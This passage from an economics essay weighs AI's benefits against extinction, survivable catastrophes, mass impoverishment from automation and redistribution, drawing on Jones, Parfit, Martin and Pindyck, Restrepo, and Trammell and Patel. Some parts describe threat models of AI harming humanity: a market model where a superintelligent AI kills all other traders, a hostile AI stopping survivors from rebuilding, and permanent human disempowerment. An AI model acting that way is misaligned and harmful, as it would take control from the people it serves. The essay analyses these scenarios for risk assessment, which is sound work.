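| 1 | 36.4% | 0.55 | 4.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.88 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.93 | 0.7% | 27% |

As γ rises, people value extra consumption less. This makes stagnation look milder, but it also makes the gain from AI smaller, and the cutoff falls even faster. A planner with γ = 3 is therefore less willing to risk stagnation than one with log utility, despite considering it much closer to prosperity. Fixing w at 0.5 for every γ would make the last figure in the bottom row 4% instead of 27%.

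The discount rate can matter even more. Growiec and Prettner do not report the relative welfare, w, of their case of fifty years of abundance followed by extinction, but it can be calculated from the risks they find tolerable. With γ at 1.5 and growth of 30%, w is about 0.10 at a discount rate of 0.2% a year, 0.39 at 1%, 0.78 at 3% and 0.92 at 5%. A 10% chance of this outcome is therefore equivalent to a 9% risk of extinction at the lowest discount rate and to less than 1% at the highest.

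As with stagnation, higher risk aversion makes this outcome look milder. At a discount rate of 1%, w rises from 0.17 to 0.39 when γ rises from 1 to 1.5. With log utility (γ = 1), people keep gaining from growth after the fiftieth year, so losing those later years does more harm.

### Dangers in the future without AI

The rule so far assumes that nothing goes wrong if society decides against AI. Let h₀ be the extinction-equivalent total in the future without AI, measured against a safe version of that future. Welfare without AI is then (1 − h₀) · W₀, and the cutoff for AI's own extinction-equivalent total rises to

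1 − (1 − δ*)(1 − h₀).

If h₀ is 5% and successful AI would remove the danger, a cutoff of 4.9% rises to just under 10%, while a cutoff of 35% rises only to 38%. If the danger would be the same with or without AI, it lowers welfare by the same proportion in both cases, and the cutoff does not change.

The future without AI can also include bad outcomes that people survive, such as the totalitarian control that Bostrom fears a pause could bring. In a model where extinction is the only bad outcome, such a pause would appear safe.

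Damon Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already put extinction on both sides of the choice, two years before Jones's working paper. In his model, safety work gradually makes a superintelligent system less dangerous to launch, but humanity is exposed to other threats while it waits. If those threats carry an annual risk b, and the launch risk falls by a fraction r each year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

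b/(b + r).

For a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, this is about 1%.

Binder leaves out both "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale) and differences between good outcomes. He says s-risks would be straightforward to include but would complicate the model. If safety work reduces the risk of every bad outcome at the same rate, his formula still holds, with the extinction-equivalent total replacing the launch risk.

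The result changes if safety work cannot reduce the third outcome. For example, making an AI more obedient does not stop a dictator from using it. Suppose the third outcome has a constant extinction-equivalent probability of 10%. Humanity should then launch when the risk of extinction reaches about 0.9%, almost the same level as before, because further waiting would not reduce the other ten percentage points. The combined total would never fall to 1%, however long humanity waited. Reducing those ten points would take a different policy, such as limits on who controls the AI.

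### What the extensions of Jones's model add

Several writers have extended Jones's model or built similar ones in online posts. They changed how long the danger lasts, how many people live and what society can do about the risk, but they kept the two outcomes.

Besides adding ordinary growth, Houlden allowed society to pause before using AI. In one example, AI brings growth of 30% a year, and a six-month pause cuts the annual risk of extinction from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause increased welfare only when the value of extra consumption fell slowly as people grew richer, and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases, the losses from delay outweighed the extra safety. Houlden later found an error in a related calculation of the best length for a pause, and with the corrected code,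 pausing is better in some additional cases. In this model, a pause can lose time and growth, but it cannot lead to a worse political system.

Houlden also showed that if AI makes the population grow in the simpler model, each percentage point of growth cancels one percentage point of annual extinction risk, because the planner values additional people the same way as people saved.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) tested several ways of valuing a larger population. In an example where AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk of extinction was 52% if welfare rose in proportion to the number of people, 36% if it rose with the logarithm of that number, and 8% with still stronger diminishing returns. Jones's original model gave 30%. In every version, all survivors share in the prosperity.

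harsimony compared these cutoffs with a list of published p(doom) estimates, whose median was 25%, and suggested that the planner would go ahead in most of the models. That depends on what the 25% contains and what it leaves out. If all of it is extinction, a further 10% chance of a half-as-good future brings the total to 30%, which removes the margin in Jones's original version. If half of it is survivable at a relative welfare of 0.8, the total is only 15%, although that is still too high for the most cautious version.

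*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from a market instead of a social planner. A superintelligent AI is one trader among many, and before trading begins it can kill all the others and take their goods. Killing them is always among its best options, because trade can never leave it with more than all the goods. One reader proposed adding to the model the value of what humans could produce, which might give the AI a reason to keep them alive. People could then survive under a powerful AI in the model, but the AI's reasons for sparing them would not determine how well they lived, so someone would still have to estimate w separately.

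## Is a catastrophe that leaves survivors just a smaller extinction?

An AI disaster could kill a tenth or half of humanity and leave the rest alive. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligent AI to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. Such a virus might kill 50%, 90% or 99% of people. This would be a partial catastrophe, a disaster that kills many people or destroys much wealth but leaves survivors who may recover.

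The three-outcome rule can include one such disaster, with its own probability and relative welfare (w). But disasters come in every size, so a fuller model needs a distribution of severity, which gives a probability for each possible death toll. Here is a simple made-up example:

| Share of people who die | Probability | Expected deaths (share of population) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
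| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 6.5% | 1.5% |

If the survivors go on to enjoy full prosperity, the extinction-equivalent probability of the whole distribution is the expected share of people who die, which is 1.5%. A model that counts only extinction includes a third of that, or 0.5%. In Jones's model, a planner with γ = 3 accepts a risk of at most 1.9% in return for 10% growth. The risk from extinction alone is about a quarter of that maximum, while the risk from the full distribution is about four fifths of it.

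The survivors may also be poorer. Suppose shared prosperity means ten times today's American consumption, which gives a utility of 6.9 in Jones's formula for γ = 2. If half of humanity dies and the rest live on half of today's American average, each survivor has a utility of 5. Welfare relative to shared prosperity is 0.5 × 5/6.9, or 0.36, so a 1% chance of this outcome counts as a 0.64% risk of extinction, compared with 0.5% if the survivors were prosperous.

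The formula becomes hard to believe if survivors are much poorer than that. Utility reaches zero at one seventh of today's American average, and below that level, survival counts as worse than death. Jones notes that American living standards are about 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most people in history did. The formula therefore implies that a return to pre-industrial poverty would be worse than extinction.

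### Jones's caveat

Jones points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases, so a planner who adds up individual welfare sees no difference. He adds that many people feel the two risks should not count equally, and that this view could lead to lower cutoffs.

The equivalence also holds for future generations in his adoption model, because births there are proportional to the number of people alive. If 10% of people die now, the population is 10% smaller at every later date, and a 10% chance of extinction now lowers the expected population by the same amount. Giving future people more weight therefore doesn't change how the two risks compare.

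Real populations can grow back. If the survivors' descendants eventually restore the old numbers, a partial catastrophe removes some of the people in one or a few generations, while extinction removes all the generations that would have followed.

### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

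Parfit's reason was the length of the future. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. He argued that two groups with different values should agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would regret all the happiness that extinction prevents. People who care little about total happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world would regret the loss of future achievements.

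Extending the example slightly shows how this view changes the ranking of risks. Let F be the value of all future generations relative to the value of the lives of everyone alive today. Extinction loses 1 + F. A catastrophe that kills a share f of people, followed by a full recovery, loses only f, so it is f/(1 + F) times as bad as extinction.

If F is zero, the two partial catastrophes in the table account for two thirds of the expected harm, and preventing them is worth twice as much as preventing extinction. If F is 1, preventing the partial catastrophes is worth as much as preventing extinction. If F is 99, extinction accounts for 98% of the harm. Parfit's figure of a billion years would put F in the millions.

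A model that counts only extinction is therefore nearly right for someone who gives the future great weight and is sure that survivors would recover. But giving the future that much weight also lowers the extinction risk that Jones's model would accept, if AI does not lower mortality. With γ = 2, even infinite consumption would not justify the example's 0.5% extinction risk if the combined discount rate were below about 0.07% a year.

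Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of his 99%. They asked participants to rank the outcomes, then asked those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last which difference was greater. In the British sample, only 23% chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. The share rose to 50% when participants were reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told that humanity would have a very long and much better future if it survived. The American figures were 19%, 39% and 67%.

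Most participants thus began much closer to Jones's planner than to Parfit. Someone who counts only deaths would call the first step four times as large as the second. But many participants changed their answer when they had to think about the future, so their first answer may reflect what they were thinking about at the time more than a settled view that future generations count for little.

A later survey also found that people care about the future when they think about extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked why extinction would be bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. In an experiment, asking some Americans first about a risk to a city of one million people lowered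 the median probability at which they would make preventing human extinction society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%. It did not change how they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current problems. These results suggest that such answers are a poor guide to the right value of F.

### Catastrophes of random size

Economists modeled catastrophes across a full range of severities before they began to write about extinction from AI. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask which of several threats, such as pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change, a society should pay to avert. In their model, consumption grows steadily until a catastrophe arrives at a random time and permanently removes a random fraction of it. They measure the harm by willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up forever to remove the threat.

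For the size of each catastrophe, they use a power distribution. If z is the fraction of consumption that remains, its probability density is

β · z^(β−1),

and the average loss is 1/(β + 1). A low β means that very large losses are fairly likely. Two of their rough estimates show why the average loss is not enough to rank threats:

| Threat | Average number per year | Average loss of consumption | Expected loss per year | Willingness to pay, γ = 2 | Willingness to pay, γ = 4 |
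|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 0.08% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 0.12% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Bioterrorism has the higher expected loss, but with γ = 4 society should pay more than twice as much to avoid the climate catastrophe. Each further loss of consumption hurts more as people get poorer, so one large loss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

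Very severe outcomes can take over the calculation completely. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the harm from a threat that strikes λ times a year depends on

λ(γ − 1) / (β − γ + 1),

which grows without limit as β falls towards γ − 1. For the climate catastrophe, β is 4, so expected welfare is minus infinity if γ is 5, even though the average loss is still 20%. There is a small chance of losing almost everything, and the utility formula has no floor as consumption approaches zero. The economist Martin Weitzman made this problem of "fat tails" famous in his work on climate change. Martin and Pindyck avoid it by assuming that β is always above γ − 1. Jones's formula has no floor either when γ is 1 or more, but consumption never falls in his models, so the problem does not arise.

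### Putting deaths and slumps on one scale

Many catastrophes mainly kill people instead of destroying wealth. The 1918 influenza killed about 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had very little effect on the consumption of the survivors. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, convert such deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. They start, as Jones does, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, and set the value of a life at seven times lifetime consumption. With γ = 2, a catastrophe that kills a share f of people is as bad as one that cuts everyone's consumption by

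1 − 1/(1 + 7f).

So the death of 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in consumption for everyone, and the death of 10% is as bad as a 41% fall.

They warn against applying the underlying evidence to mass deaths, but Jones uses the same kind of evidence to value the loss of everyone. Valued at seven times lifetime consumption, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion. That is roughly four times what the American economy will produce in 40 years, so the method overstates what society would pay to save them. It also greatly understates what a single person facing certain death would pay to survive.

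Martin and Pindyck use data on economic slumps that the economists Robert Barro and José Ursúa gathered on 36 countries since 1870. Many of these slumps came from the two world wars and the Great Depression. Barro's research on rare disasters shows that occasional deep slumps can account for a large part of the cost of economic uncertainty.

Martin and Pindyck fitted one distribution to the worldwide data and another to the American data, with the 2008 recession added. The worldwide fit gives a 52% probability of at least one slump of 10% or more in the next 20 years, and the American fit gives 56%. For a slump of 25% or more, the probabilities are 18% and 3%. Forecasts based on the historical record can therefore be similar for ordinary disasters and very different for severe ones. A collapse of civilisation would be much further from anything in the data.

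### Why threats cannot be judged one at a time

Martin and Pindyck's 2015 paper begins with a simple example in which two identical catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% later. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption, and total welfare is the sum for the two dates.

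| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to avert exactly one. Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remains, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test at a cost of 35%. But once society has paid to avert one, averting the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than it would cost.

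The threat of the second catastrophe also raises the value of averting the first, because it makes people poorer in the future and so makes it more important to protect the consumption they still have. If the first catastrophe were the only one, society would pay at most 33% to avert it, which is less than averting it would cost.

To choose among many threats in the full model, Martin and Pindyck convert each willingness to pay into a benefit B and each cost into a utility cost K. If x is the fraction of consumption in question, the conversion is (1 − x)^(1−γ) − 1. Society should then avert the set of threats with the highest value of

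(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s).

The best set of catastrophes to avert may leave out the largest one. In one example with γ = 2, averting the largest of three catastrophes costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. The formula gives its highest value, 1.41, for averting the two smaller ones, compared with 1.37 for averting all three and 1.33 for averting only the largest.

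With log utility, we can judge each threat separately. This is nearly true for higher γ if the threats are minor even when combined, but a catastrophe on the scale that AI researchers fear would not be minor.

A threat of poverty can make it more valuable to avert other disasters, but a threat of extinction makes it less valuable, because there is less chance of a future to protect. Suppose one danger has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and a second, independent danger has a 10% chance. Removing the second raises the probability of survival from 45% to 50%, a gain of 5 percentage points. Without the first danger, the gain would be 10 points.

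### Whether survivors would rebuild

Parfit's argument depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, many more than were alive when farming began. The survivors would also inherit crops, tools and books. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that a collapsed civilisation would probably recover, partly because people in several isolated parts of the world developed civilisation independently.

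History offers some evidence that survivors can recover, but only from much smaller disasters. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and European civilisation survived. Martin and Pindyck report that after the economic slumps in data like Barro's, countries regained about half of the lost output on average.

There are also reasons to doubt that survivors would recover. People have already mined much of the coal and metal ore that was easiest to reach. Modern farming relies on fuel, fertiliser and machinery that a small population might not be able to produce. Nielsen notes that a catastrophe could set off wars, ecological collapse or the breakdown of infrastructure, which could eventually lead to extinction. No past collapse has affected the whole world at once, so there are no similar cases from which to estimate the chance of recovery.

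Recovery also depends on what caused the disaster. A virus may die out or become milder, but a hostile AI that survived the catastrophe could prevent people from rebuilding. If the AI stopped working, as in one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, people would be free to rebuild but might have lost the skills to do so.

Let q be the chance that the survivors never rebuild. For simplicity, suppose that a failed recovery loses the whole value of the future, as extinction would. A catastrophe that kills a share f of people then has an expected loss of f + qF, and is as bad as a fraction

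(f + qF) / (1 + F)

of an extinction. As F grows, this fraction approaches q. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore judge a partial catastrophe almost entirely by the chance that humanity never recovers, and very little by the number of deaths.

The next table applies this to the original example. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that recovery fails in 1% of cases after a tenth of people die and in 10% after half die.

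| Weight of future generations (F) | Population never grows back | Survivors always rebuild | Survivors sometimes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.08% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.74% |
| 99 | 1.5% | 0.51% | 0.66% |

All the figures are extinction-equivalent probabilities. The first column follows Jones's assumption that a smaller population stays proportionally smaller forever, so the weight of the future makes no difference. In the last column, the total approaches 0.65% as F grows. That limit is the existential risk in Bostrom's sense, a 0.5% chance of extinction plus a 0.15% chance of a disaster from which humanity never recovers. If humanity failed to recover half the time after losing half its population, disasters of that size alone would add as much existential risk as extinction does.

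Parfit's ranking can also reverse. The loss in going from peace to 99% dead is 0.99 + qF, and the loss in going from 99% to 100% dead is 0.01 + (1 − q)F. When F is very large, the second loss is greater only if q is below 50%. If the survivors would probably fail to rebuild, most of the expected loss comes from the first step.

Measures that help survivors rebuild, such as stores of seeds and technical manuals, have no value in a model where the only catastrophe is extinction. They may be worth a lot to someone who gives great weight to the future and thinks recovery might fail.

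The speed of recovery also matters if the planner discounts the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the first century contains 63% of the value of a constant, perpetual stream of welfare, so a recovery that takes a century comes too late to restore most of the lost value. Without discounting, a thousand-year delay would be only a millionth of Parfit's billion years.

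## What if AI makes the economy rich and most people gain little?

AI could also leave most people little better off without killing anyone. Jones's models cannot include this outcome because their representative agent consumes the average amount. If average consumption rises tenfold, so does the agent's, even if a small minority receives all the extra goods. The extinction cutoff is therefore the same whether growth enriches everyone or only a few people.

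### Ten times richer on average

Suppose everyone consumes 1 unit today and AI raises the average to 10. If people share the gain equally, each consumes 10. But if 90% of people stay at 1, the other 10% consume 91 each, and the average is still 10.

A planner can compare these futures by their equally distributed equivalent, a measure that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. It is the consumption level which, if everyone had it, would give the same total welfare as the actual unequal distribution. For the unequal future with γ = 2, it is

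1 / (0.9/1 + 0.1/91) = 1.11.

The planner therefore values this future only as much as one where everyone consumes 11% more than today. With log utility, the equivalent gain is 57%, because 91^0.1 is about 1.57.

The extinction cutoff falls as well. In a simplified version of Jones's γ = 2 case, AI raises consumption once and there is no other growth. Utility from consumption c is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 without AI and 6.9 if everyone consumes 10. The cutoff is then 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%. If only a tenth of people gain, average utility is 6.1 and the cutoff is 1.6%.

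Now suppose the 90% lose half of today's consumption while the average still rises to 10. Average utility is then 5.2, lower than without AI, so AI is worse than no AI even with no risk of extinction. The table shows the same calculations for other values of γ, using Jones's method of setting the value of life.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Gain in the equally distributed equivalent if 90% stay at 1 | Cutoff if everyone consumes 10 | Cutoff if 90% stay at 1 | Cutoff if 90% fall to 0.5 |
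|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 244% | 42% | 22% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 28% | 7.0% | AI not worthwhile |
| 2 | 11% | 13% | 1.6% | AI not worthwhile |
| 3 | 5% | 7.6% | 0.8% | AI not worthwhile |

When utility has an upper limit, gains to the richest can offset only small losses for everyone else. With γ = 2, a 10% fall in the consumption of the poorer 90% cancels out the gain from even infinite consumption for the richest tenth. With log utility, enough wealth at the top can offset any loss, but the richest tenth would have to consume 512 times today's amount to offset a halving of everyone else's consumption. A planner with γ = 0.5, within the range Lashkari defended, would accept a 17% risk of extinction for a future in which nine people in ten are poorer.

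In these calculations, γ determines both how averse people are to risk and how much an extra dollar is worth to a poor person compared with a rich one. Someone who also dislikes inequality for its own sake would choose lower cutoffs.

Longer lives could matter more than the distribution of consumption. Suppose AI also halves the death rate, as in one of Jones's cases, and the poorer 90% still consume no more than before. With γ = 2 and his discount rates, the cutoff is 26% if everyone lives longer, but only about 5% if just the richest tenth do.

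### Why income could shift from wages to capital

Most people live mainly on wages, so whether they would gain from AI depends largely on what it does to their pay. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model machines that are perfect substitutes for workers. Output is

Y = F(K, H + M),

where K is traditional capital, such as buildings, H is human labour and M is machine labour. In the short run, K is fixed. Each extra machine makes labour more plentiful and capital relatively scarcer, so wages fall and the owners of capital gain what existing labour loses. For example, if wages make up two thirds of income in a standard (Cobb-Douglas) version of this economy, using machines to double the supply of labour raises output by 59% but cuts the wage by 21%. Human workers' share of income falls from two thirds to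 one third.

In the long run, people build more capital to go with the extra labour. In the simplest case, this restores the old wage, although workers' share of income still approaches zero as the machines multiply. If growth is eventually limited by a resource that nobody can produce, such as land, its owners receive all the benefits. Korinek and Stiglitz consider this case easy to fix, because taxing land does not reduce its supply.

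In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) also finds that labour's share of income falls to zero, but he is more confident about wages. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", and that compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, which pay people and the owners of computers what each adds to output.

Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In the model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some supplementary work to humans. In either kind of work, nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to do the job with computers.

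Under this limit on pay, wages do not depend on economic growth. Suppose it would take one unit of compute to replace all human workers, and the economy has nine units. Labour then earns 10% of total income. If compute grows to 999 units, labour's share falls to 0.1%, although wages have not changed.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Some of them could always set up a separate zone without AI and produce what people produced before, so in efficient markets workers must together earn at least that much. But this applies only to total wages, and people whose skills were valuable because they were scarce could still lose. The argument also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people in the separate zone would have to pay more too. Restrepo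 thinks this danger is limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has none, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation might not help workers. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Thompson and his co-authors also warn that AI companies' shareholders could become powerful enough to stop markets from paying workers what they contribute.

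If Restrepo is right, most people in the tenfold example would probably stay at 1 or do somewhat better. If wages fell, or land and energy prices rose faster than wages, many people could end up in the last column of the table, where AI is usually not worthwhile.

### Who would own the capital?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask how unequal the world would become once nearly all income comes from capital. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers to run them, so as the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But they expect him to be right about a fully automated economy, where machines no longer need workers.

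According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% of Americans already own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. In a harsher version of the tenfold example, consumption would depend only on stock ownership, with no wages or government support. The bottom half would then consume 0.2 each and the next 40% would consume 1.5. With γ = 2, the equally distributed equivalent would be 0.36, or 64% below today's level. Average consumption would have to rise 28-fold, instead of tenfold, before the planner preferred this future to the present.

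Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with relative inequality. They do not predict this kind of poverty, and they allow that wages could be very high after full automation. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 in the United States before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

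Rich people would probably save more and earn more, which would increase inequality further. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so only their founders, employees and large investors can own them. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import modern equipment for their underused workers to use.

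A high Gini coefficient does not by itself imply a low extinction cutoff, because the planner's utility depends on how much people consume, not on their share. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold and the poorer 90% receive only 1% of the output. Each of them consumes 11 times as much as today, and with γ = 2 the cutoff is slightly higher than if everyone's consumption rose tenfold.

Some replies to Trammell and Patel question their scenario's assumptions. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people debating the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated and may not realise they are relying on them. Trammell and Patel explicitly assume that labour's share of income falls to almost nothing. The newsletter article *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) accepts that capital's share could rise a long way but argues that it would reach 100% only under extreme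 conditions.

One way for that to happen is for machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task. The other is for capital to accumulate without limit, which requires its return to stay high enough forever. Rapid progress makes this harder because it quickly makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, new machines must earn more than 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps when capital's share is 70% or 80%. Restrepo avoids this question by assuming that compute grows without limit.

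The difference between 80% and 100% matters a lot to workers. If the economy is ten times as large and labour's share has fallen from 60% to 20%, total wages are still more than three times as high as today. They fall below today's level only if labour's share drops under 6%.

### Why people might block AI that makes the economy richer

People who expect to lose from AI have a reason to oppose it even if the economy as a whole would gain. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models such a case to help explain the high prices of AI stocks. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline, and he corrected a few errors by hand.

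In the paper's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises output by 50% but halves the share that goes to a typical household, so the household's consumption falls by 25% (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The household can partly protect itself by buying AI stocks, which pay more when the leap happens. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, this demand makes AI stocks about twice as expensive as other stocks, relative to their dividends. But the household cannot buy enough to cover its losses, because founders and early investors hold much of the capital privately and some of the companies that will benefit do not exist yet.

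An extension of the model adds a favourable kind of leap that is more likely than the harmful one. The household starts with 70% of all consumption. If a leap happens, there is a 70% chance that the household ends up with all consumption, which raises its own to 2.1 times the old level, and a 30% chance that its consumption falls by 25%. With a γ of 10, the household chooses to block AI at a cost of 1% of its consumption forever. If it could buy a stake in all AI capital, it would consume 50% more after either kind of leap and would let development go ahead.

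Chen writes in his preface that the general proposition behind this example is incorrect as stated and holds only if there is no risk of extinction. But the example includes a 5% chance that a leap causes extinction, and the paper sets the utility of extinction at zero. Its utility formula has no constant like Jones's ū, so with γ above 1 every level of consumption has negative utility, and extinction counts as an improvement. The model is therefore more useful for studying losses of income than for weighing them against extinction.

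The household's choice also depends on very high risk aversion. Leaving extinction aside, a household with γ = 10 finds the gamble as bad as a guaranteed 14% fall in consumption. With γ = 2, it finds the same gamble as good as a guaranteed 38% rise. The household is about indifferent between taking the gamble and forgoing it when γ is close to 5, which is higher than any value Jones used in his tables.

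Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion without relying on risk aversion. If AI is certain to make workers poorer and nobody compensates them, they act rationally in resisting it. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that compensation is insurance people would have bought, had they been able to, before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators. If redistribution costs nothing, everyone can gain from AI and has a reason to support it, but if it is too expensive, fully compensating the losers may be impossible.

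### Would abundance make redistribution cheap?

The main reply to these worries is that a rich enough economy can afford to share even if its government wastes much of the money. In Chen's example of a much larger leap, output rises tenfold while the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. The government then taxes the AI owners' consumption at 30% and loses 27% of the revenue to waste. The household then consumes 3.5 times as much as before the leap. Even if the government lost 80% of the revenue, the household would consume about a third more than before the leap.

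The same reasoning works in Jones's framework. In the tenfold example with γ = 2, a flat 10% tax on everyone's consumption, paid out in equal amounts, would raise the consumption of the poorer 90% from 1 to 1.9 and the cutoff from 1.6% to 8%. If half the revenue were wasted, the cutoff would still be 5.6%, and the tax would stop helping only if about 90% of the revenue were wasted. So using a representative agent is a much smaller error if the modeller is confident that governments will redistribute even modestly.

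Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated internationally because investors can move their money to countries with lower taxes. Money would move faster in an automated economy with higher returns. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new earnings into the other. If capital earns 100% a year, the lower-tax country will have at least twice as much of the investor's capital within a year. At today's returns, the same shift would take a decade or more.

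Economic Forces objects that even a worldwide capital tax would hurt workers while labour still matters. Investors could avoid the tax by saving less, leaving workers with less equipment and lower wages. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel point out that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving in the kind of economy they describe. But ownership of capital would still become more concentrated, and they worry this could give a few people political power over everyone else.

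Redistribution requires governments willing to tax or rich people willing to give money away. Trammell and Patel think it should become politically easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Korinek and Stiglitz write that innovators in a democracy have good reason to share their gains, since workers could otherwise vote to stop them. But each innovator has little effect on overall inequality and so has little reason to act alone. Rich innovators may also use their money to fight taxes.

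Redistribution between countries would be harder still, because people in poor countries cannot vote for taxes in rich ones. Rich countries can already afford to give far more, but their official aid has stayed at around a third of one per cent of national income for decades. If people in a few countries own most of the AI capital, cheap redistribution within those countries would not help most of the world's people.

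Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is a current example of a company whose owners have promised to give while keeping control. Its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public set out five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Its seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on general matters through a single special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company largely indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

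The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that they can do so without losing their special vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public can now buy shares, which closed at $88.91 on 20 November. This opens up some of the capital that households in Chen's model cannot buy, but only to people with savings to invest.

Giving on that scale could make a large difference if all owners did it. If the richest tenth in the tenfold example gave 80% of their consumption to everyone else in equal shares, the cutoff for γ = 2 would return almost to 13%. But the Anthropic pledge covers only the holdings of seven people. Donors also usually choose which causes to support and when to give, whereas a tax and transfer system can guarantee everyone an income.

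## Could people survive AI but permanently lose control?

A guaranteed income funded by taxes on AI would protect people from poverty, but it would not give them control over the economy. They could live comfortably and still be permanently disempowered, an outcome that Growiec and Prettner count as doom alongside extinction.

### What counts as permanent disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set two conditions for a permanent loss of control. Humanity must lose meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI alone meets neither condition. A society could leave its power grids, hospitals and tax offices to AI and still be in control, provided people could replace the systems, change their goals or overrule their decisions.

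| Situation | Do people survive? | Do they shape their collective future? | Could they regain that ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | Yes | Yes | They still have it |
| Temporary loss of influence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction | No | No | No |

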